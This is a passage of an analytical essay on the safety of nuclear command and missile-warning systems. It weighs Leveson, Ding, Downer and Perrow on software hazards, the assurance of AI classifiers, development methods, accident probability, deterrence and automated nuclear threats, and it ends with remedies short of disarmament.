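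The analysts found several ways around this protection, the first two of which require no broken part. Operators could choose which conditions made a track inactive, and if they switched off every condition, old tracks stayed active indefinitely. An accidental authorization would then make the launch station ready with nothing in the sky. A command meant for a test could also reach live interceptors in the short interval before the computer registered that someone had reconnected them. Because "Fire Enable" and its cancellation used different channels, a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order.

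The same method applies to a hypothetical warning program that labels a track "confirmed" after comparing satellite and radar data. The label is dangerous if there is no missile.

| How a false "confirmed" label could arise | Limit that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| The satellite link drops and the program reuses an old reading | The label expires unless both readings are recent |
| The classifier has never seen a new type of space rocket | Officers check launch notices before the label appears |
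| The satellite and radar crews each assume that the other has checked the raw data | One named officer must check both |
| A correction arrives before the message it corrects | Each message carries a number, and the program ignores older ones |
| A simulated missile enters the live system | Test data carries a mark that the live program rejects |

STPA produces a list of hazards without estimating how likely each one is, and analysts can still overlook some. Learned components make the list harder to complete, because analysts cannot tell from a classifier's design which harmless events it would mistake for missiles. Most of the safety limits therefore have to be in the software and procedures around the classifier.

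### Whether AI can be assured for nuclear command

Leveson concluded in 2019 that NC3 should use only the most rigorous development methods, and that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She did not expect adequate trust in AI in the foreseeable future, even with her own methods of analysis. She credited the lack of nuclear accidents largely to conservative engineering, including simple mechanical devices that prevent accidental detonation.

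Her history fits the weapons better than the warning system, which already depended on software during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Officers recognized those alarms as false by checking other data, so keeping software out of critical functions cannot explain why they did not escalate.

Her view of AI has held up better, though not completely, because researchers can now prove some narrow properties of neural networks. But nobody can write a complete mathematical description of how a missile attack appears in sensor data, so developers have no complete specification against which to prove a classifier correct. They can run huge numbers of tests, and three million simulated events without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below one in a million. That figure would apply only to events like the simulated ones, however, and Assaad and Williams still saw realistic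 testing as a problem in 2026.

Chen confirmed in the same year that language models can fail together, so redundancy does not solve the problem either. This research supports Leveson's doubts, but it does not show that assurance is impossible, because none of it tested a missile-warning classifier.

Leveson's own theory also gives a reason to soften her ban. Leveson and colleagues say that a system can be safe with unreliable components if their failures cannot create a dangerous state. A tool that only reports sensor faults might meet this condition, but the failures of a classifier that decides whether a warning is real are much harder to contain. Officers may miss an attack if the surrounding system is too cautious about the classifier's alarms, or respond to a false alarm if it accepts them too readily.

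### Mistakes made before anyone uses the software

Leveson's method is most useful early in design, before mistakes become expensive to fix. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that Perrow and the high-reliability theorists both start their analysis too late. They concentrate on how an organization runs a system after receiving it, but officials and contractors may have made the decisive mistakes years earlier.

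Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which contractors settle the requirements first, then design, build, test and deliver the software. Operators often see the software only near the end. By then, a confusing screen may be too expensive to change, and nobody has had a chance to discover how crews will use the system. He examines three accidents and one success.

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The altitude readings from its Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare successive readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. His supervisor said the Navy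 had not asked for one. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. He granted that his managers had some good objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading the crew.

Another possible cause fits Perrow's theory better. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen this confusion and made the system alert the crew to the change.

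The Patriot air-defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. It shot down aircraft in two of them, and in the other its radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Raytheon won a contract to modernize Patriot's software in 1985, and developers left most evaluation by users until the system was nearly complete. The software upgrades met their technical requirements but left weaknesses that crews had to cope with. After the shootdowns, the Army began a review of the operators' alertness, but the reviewers ended up stressing faulty early design concepts. Ding accepts that the false missile track behind the F/A-18 shootdown was hard to predict and fits normal accident theory.

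In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had put the navigation system into backup mode, which allowed several stations to take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and its designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But investigators also found that the sailors on the bridge were exhausted and poorly trained on the system, as a high-reliability theorist might have expected.

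Ding's example of a success is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when American forces and their partners flew out more than 120,000 people. The Air Force planned flights with software from its Kessel Run unit, which develops programs in short cycles and revises them with users. When the growing number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours, partly by asking planners what they needed.

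The three accidents make a good case for letting operators try software early. The Kabul case is weaker because it shows how quickly the team repaired an outage, not that its methods prevented accidents over many years. Ding also compares three failures of waterfall development with one success of iterative development. Without a successful waterfall project or a failed iterative one, his cases cannot show how much the development method changes the risk.

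### Whether to specify first or revise with users

Leveson describes one of the missing cases, the space shuttle's flight software. NASA and its contractors wrote detailed requirements before they began coding, then reviewed and tested the software exhaustively, and very few errors appeared in flight. Leveson calls it "nonsensical" to argue that engineers must build something before they can know what to build, at least when lives depend on it. She specifically criticizes Agile, the family of iterative methods that Ding wants the Pentagon to adopt more widely.

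Ding and Leveson disagree less about nuclear command than about military software in general. Ding cites Leveson and accepts that continuous releases without a full specification may not suit NC3. The shuttle program also gave NASA, the customer, close control throughout development. A command could likewise let officers try prototypes early while requiring a complete specification before any software entered service.

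Early testing by operators and early specification also catch different mistakes. Officers trying a prototype could have noticed that a display hid an aircraft's change in altitude, but they probably would not have discovered that two messages could arrive in the wrong order, a problem STPA is well suited to. The Mars lander had no crew to report problems with its software.

An experiment could separate the two effects. Teams would build the same simulated warning display, some with a full specification at the start and some without, and half of each group would work with serving officers from the beginning. The researchers would give every team the same hidden hazards, including confusing displays and badly timed messages, then count how many remained at delivery and how many new ones each revision introduced. If Ding is right about iteration, teams that revised their requirements with officers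 should deliver displays with fewer hazards than teams that consulted officers but settled the requirements early. Leveson would expect the reverse for hazards that arise between components.

Researchers would need much longer to settle the question using accident records. Even if 20 percent of projects using one method led to a serious accident and only 10 percent of those using the other did, researchers would need about 200 projects of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Navy's move towards continuous development for Aegis may provide some evidence, but the ships, crews and threats will change at the same time.

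### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong

Careful specification and early testing depend on what engineers know. Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for a disaster caused by a reasonable technical belief that turned out to be false. Such an accident does not require a complex system or multiple failures.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In 1988 an 18-foot section of the Boeing 737's fuselage tore away over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the metal skin to stop any tear before it spread far. The company had also pressurized and depressurized a test section 150,000 times, twice the number planned for an aircraft's lifetime, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flawed bonding, which let in salty air and water. Tiny cracks between its rivets joined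 faster than engineers had thought possible, creating a tear too long for the safety design to stop.

Perrow would call this a component failure, and therefore preventable. Downer replies that no test can reproduce every condition that might matter, because engineers have to decide in advance which ones matter. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common with new technology. They are also likely to recur until someone finds the mistaken belief, whereas a normal accident rarely repeats itself exactly. But once engineers understand one epistemic accident, they can often prevent another like it.

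It can be hard to tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one. Investigators criticized Aloha's maintenance, though the airline said it had followed the rules. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, also suggests that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was partly an epistemic accident, because the plant's designers had used the best earthquake science of their time. He acknowledges that the science had arguably advanced before the 2011 tsunami, which weakens the example.

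At Fukushima, the same assumptions about earthquakes shaped both the plant's flood defenses and the models regulators used to check them, so the checks could repeat the designers' mistake. A missile-warning classifier trained and tested on the same simulated attacks would carry the same risk, even if it were simple and the officers using it had plenty of time.

Aircraft makers reduce this risk by changing proven designs slowly. They took a long time to replace aluminum with composite materials, partly because they had learned so much from decades of accidents with aluminum. A warning command could be equally cautious about replacing its old software, but without real attacks to learn from, it could keep a false belief about attacks for decades.

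## Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear weapons, reconsidered

Even with careful engineering, a warning command can hold a false belief about nuclear attacks, and it might discover the error only during a real attack or a dangerous false alarm. Perrow thought society should not run such a risk at all, and in the last chapter of *Normal Accidents* he argued for giving up nuclear weapons.

### How Perrow reached his conclusion

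Perrow rated each technology on two scales. Net catastrophic potential measured the harm that normal accidents and ordinary component failures could cause. The cost of alternatives measured the cost of getting the same benefits another way or going without them. He admitted that the ratings were impressionistic. *Book Review* (Piccard, 2011), a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, describes the three groups of technologies.

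| Recommendation | Ratings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining |

Perrow did not number his premises, but his argument about nuclear weapons runs roughly as follows.

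1. A system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw, however well people run it.
2. Nuclear weapons and the forces that operate them form such a system.
3. An accident in this system could kill millions of people, most of them bystanders or members of future generations who never accepted the risk.
4. No improvement in design, training or organization would make such an accident unlikely enough.
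5. Society could do without nuclear weapons at a tolerable cost.
6. Society should abandon a technology if its accidents could be that large and doing without it would cost that little.

Conclusion: society should abandon nuclear weapons.

Perrow's view had not softened by 2011. After the Fukushima disaster that year, he wrote in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Perrow, 2011) that, of the things people build, only nuclear bombs had as much catastrophic potential as nuclear power plants. That November, he argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

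### Whether engineers could make the weapons safe enough

Andrew Hopkins and other critics say that normal accident theory explains very few accidents. This objection weakens Perrow's policy argument less than his theory, because his scale of catastrophic potential includes component failures, so a war started by one broken chip would count as much as one started by an unforeseeable interaction.

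Perrow's own account of the warning system poses a greater difficulty for his case. He wrote in *Normal Accidents* that because the system has to deal with so many false signals, it "probably has its responses worked out quite well". He also listed military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents separately on his chart, and an accident with a weapon need not start a war. The Thule crash, for example, scattered plutonium over the ice but killed only one man.

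Dulac and colleagues, in *Beyond Normal Accidents*, call Perrow's conclusion overly pessimistic. Accidental detonation is a good example in their favor. Leveson attributes the absence of such accidents to three simple protections, which she calls isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the bomb. Incompatibility means that arming the bomb requires a signal that a stray current could not produce. Inoperability means that a fire or crash disables the bomb before destroying the other protections.

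A bomb's safety devices prevent accidental detonation by distinguishing a proper order from an accident. No similar device can stop a launch based on a false warning, because a president misled by the warning would still give a proper order. Perrow claimed that nothing can make these systems safe enough. Engineers have therefore refuted his claim for accidental detonations, but not for launches based on false warnings.

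### What the yearly probability changes

Normal accident theory predicts an accident "eventually" but gives no rate. If the probability of accidental nuclear war is *p* in every year and the years are independent, the probability of at least one such war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Yearly probability | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
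| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | 98% |

The last row uses the highest yearly risk that is comfortably consistent with 77 years of peace. An accidental nuclear war would more likely than not happen during the lifetime of a child born today if the risk were 1 percent a year, but almost certainly would not if it were 0.01 percent.

Expert estimates vary too widely to show which row is right. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes a 2005 survey that asked 79 specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack anywhere in the next ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and only 18 of them chose the most common range, 1 to 9 percent. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at no more than one in 100. Martin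 Hellman estimated the yearly risk of nuclear use in a similar future crisis at 0.1 to 0.2 percent, or 5 to 10 percent over 50 years.

These figures include deliberate attacks, so none is an estimate of accidental war. In a volume he edited, Scouras brings together historical cases, expert judgement, engineering risk models and complex systems theory, but he doubts that even this combination will give a precise figure.

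The word "eventually" is also justified only if the yearly risk does not keep falling. If the risk starts at 1 percent and drops by a twentieth of its value each year, the chance of an accidental war ever happening is only about 18 percent. Perrow's argument needs the risk to stay above some minimum. His theory gives a reason to expect such a minimum but does not specify how high it is.

### Deterrence and the price of disarming

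Perrow rated the cost of doing without nuclear weapons as low, but he did not think disarmament was safe. *Normal Accidents* lists unilateral nuclear disarmament, along with a guaranteed income, among the risks that military and corporate leaders refuse to take. Perrow calls disarmament "a risky venture" that could prevent nuclear accidents and help the economy. He complained that leaders who urged the public to accept technological risks became cautious when a risk threatened their own power. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the cost of disarmament would be low.

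The main drawback of abandoning nuclear weapons would be the loss of deterrence. Scouras reports the argument that nuclear weapons have saved many lives by preventing large conventional wars between major powers, though he thinks deterrence may have received too much credit. Suppose, for illustration, that an accidental nuclear war would kill 500 million people and a conventional world war 50 million. If the yearly chance of accidental war is 0.1 percent, keeping the weapons saves lives on average if they prevent more than one such conventional war per century. At 1 percent, they would have to prevent more than one per decade. Two world wars began in the first 45 years of the twentieth century, so the weapons might be worth keeping at the lower probability but probably not at the higher one.

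The best-known debate about these risks is between Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist, and Scott Sagan. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful. In his view, leaders can easily picture what a nuclear war would do to their own country, so even a modest chance of retaliation will restrain them. A small arsenal is enough to create that chance, and a government with few weapons will guard them closely.

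Sagan replied that military organizations with their own routines and interests run nuclear arsenals, not governments acting as single rational actors. He compared the two theories on three requirements for stable deterrence: countries must not attack a rival before the rival's arsenal is ready, they must build forces that can survive a first strike, and they must prevent accidental and unauthorized use. In his view, military organizations left to themselves could fail at all three. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, notes that public discussion in most countries starts from the assumption that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, which Waltz rejected.

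Their debate was about new nuclear states, but the dispute over accidents applies to old ones too. Waltz has a good answer to some false warnings, since a leader who fears retaliation has good reason to wait for proof of an attack. But the leader can wait only if enough weapons would survive the attack. Waltz's case therefore supports having nuclear weapons much more than it supports keeping them ready to fire within minutes.

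Other evidence on deterrence is mixed. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites studies which found that nuclear-armed states fought less often and that their crises more often ended without violence, but it also cites later researchers who questioned the statistical methods. It also cites Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear threats rarely achieve anything beyond self-defense. If that is right, a country that disarmed would lose protection against attack but little of its ability to coerce other countries.

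The risks that remain after disarmament depend on how countries disarm. If the United States disarmed alone, Russia and China could still have an accidental war with each other or threaten the United States without fear of nuclear retaliation. If every nuclear power disarmed, they would still know how to build the weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 2009 that former nuclear powers would keep plans for rapid rearmament, so every crisis could become a race to rebuild. In Perrow's terms, some tight coupling would remain, but rebuilding a weapon would take weeks or months, far longer than the minutes a missile warning allows for a decision.

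Some people who commanded nuclear forces concluded that the weapons were not worth the risk. General George Lee Butler commanded American strategic nuclear forces from 1991 to 1994. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, he said in 1998 that he had seen "the catastrophic failure of both men and machines", and 60 retired generals and admirals had endorsed eliminating nuclear weapons completely two years earlier. Sagan also moved towards this goal. In a 2010 exchange with Waltz in *The National Interest*, he argued for working towards a world without nuclear weapons, which Waltz opposed.

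### What AI does to the calculation

AI could raise or lower the yearly probability. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. They rate this danger well above that of autonomous drone swarms, which they think are still too expensive to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. Their six scenarios are hypothetical, and they don't assign probabilities to them.

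The case for lower risk is at least as concrete. Software that rejects false tracks or spots a failing sensor would address faults that have caused false alarms. Agahi adds that a better picture of the threat could help officials decide under pressure. But she points out that detecting a launch is easier than working out what it means, which depends on political and military context the software may lack. She also cites the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against accepting AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike involved ground targets, so it is weak evidence about missile warning.

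A third possibility is that AI leaves the risk about where it was but makes it harder to estimate. Suppose analysts were confident of a 0.1 percent yearly risk before a command installed a learned component, and afterwards they think 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely. Their estimate of the chance of accidental war within 50 years rises from about 5 percent to about 20 percent, the average of 0.5 and 39 percent. The new system may well be safer, but a reasonable person should still be more worried, because the bad case would raise the chance of war far more than the good case would lower it.

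Uncertainty raises the average risk only when the possible increase is larger than the possible decrease. If the analysts instead thought that yearly risks of zero and 0.2 percent were equally likely, the 50-year chance would stay at about 5 percent. A larger possible increase is plausible for a system whose yearly risk is already low, since that risk cannot fall below zero.

Precautionary arguments go further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the risk. Perrow reasoned this way about nuclear power, which he said he judged by its potential consequences, not its observed ones. He also defended people who saw one reactor accident and suspected that the experts' low estimates were wrong. AI strengthens this argument because replacing old software makes part of the operating record irrelevant, so defenders of the arsenal would lose some of their best evidence even if nothing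 had gone wrong.

Others deny that ignorance of the risks justifies abandoning nuclear weapons, because the effects of disarmament are uncertain too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to precautionary principles in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that if every option could end badly, a rule against unproven risks forbids all of them. Scouras says that analysts often do not know whether a measure such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the overall risk of nuclear war. A simpler reply is that if AI is the source of the new uncertainty, a government can remove the AI and keep the weapons. The precautionary argument is therefore stronger against machine learning in warning systems than against nuclear weapons as a whole.

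### Threats that benefit from tight coupling

A government might also want tight coupling. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable, because the prospect of destruction would not deter a machine from carrying it out. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine. When activated, its Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who still had to act. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz described the system's purpose as defensive, since it guaranteed retaliation, but warned that a government could use full automation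 to protect a conquest.

Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin controlled the nuclear weapons, and others read that an AI system would launch them automatically. The 117 members of Parliament who took part read both versions, in random order.

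| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO acts | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No difference |
| Less support for NATO action | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

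The members of Parliament became less willing to fight, even though they did not think the threat was more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have used the unprecedented machine as an excuse to back down. The result still weakens the claim that automation works by making threats more believable. The researchers also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which a real government would struggle to prove. In the first survey, more than 40 percent of the public still supported NATO action against the automated threat.

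Schwartz and Horowitz think no country should build such a system. Their findings still count against Perrow's view that a country would lose little by disarming, because a country without nuclear weapons could face an automated threat with no means of retaliation. The findings also strengthen his argument about danger, because a government that wants an opponent to fear an accident has to make an accident possible.

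### Remedies short of abandonment

Governments can change one of Perrow's variables without giving up the weapons.

| Measure | Interactive complexity | Tight coupling | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep learned components out of warning | Prevents an increase | Little direct effect | Loses any gain in accuracy; AI can still enter through intelligence reports |
| Simplify the chain and separate it from conventional networks | Reduces it | May loosen it slightly | Fewer backups and less shared data |
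| End reliance on launch under attack | No direct effect | Loosens assessment and decision | An attack could destroy land-based missiles |
| Lower alert levels, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles | Adds some steps | Loosens the last step | A race to restore readiness in a crisis |
| Abandon the weapons | Removes the system | Removes it, apart from any race to rearm | Loses deterrence |

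Keeping learned components out of warning systems is the easiest choice for the United States now, since most of the known projects are unfinished and Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened without AI, so this would at best preserve the old level of risk. Simplifying the chain would also address older hazards. Leveson observes that the most successful complex systems of the past were simple and used rigorous, straightforward processes. Designers must still make sure that any link they remove is not one that exposes false alarms, as the direct sensor lines did in 1979.

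Ending reliance on launch under attack would do more, because the flight time of the enemy's missiles would no longer set the deadline for a decision. Suppose officers can explain half of the remaining false warnings every five minutes. A quarter would remain unexplained after ten minutes, but only about one in 4,000 after an hour. The extra time helps whether the false warning came from a chip, a classifier or a misleading intelligence summary, so it also protects against errors from AI that nobody knew was in the system. It would not help if every channel kept repeating the same error and no other evidence arrived.

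The United States could make this change alone if its submarines and a legitimate chain of command would survive an attack. Rivals could not easily verify it, since the missiles could still launch quickly. Storing warheads separately is easier to verify and delays a mistaken order, but moving them back during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Either measure would be much riskier for a country with vulnerable bases or few submarines.

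Sagan made proposals of this more modest kind. One reviewer noted that *The Limits of Safety* includes practical suggestions for any nation's nuclear planners. He favored relying less on forces that have to launch within minutes, and he wanted independent outsiders to examine safety because military organizations have reasons to hide their mistakes. In 2009 he also argued that the United States should promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to keep its own forces ready to fire on warning, though it might not believe the promise in a crisis.

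Supporting these measures requires less agreement about the probability of war than supporting abandonment does. If the yearly risk were 0.01 percent, giving up deterrence could easily lead to more deaths than it prevented, but an extra hour to check a warning would still be worthwhile if the surviving forces could deter an attack. If the risk were 1 percent, the extra hour might not reduce it enough, and Perrow's argument for negotiating the weapons away would be much harder to answer.
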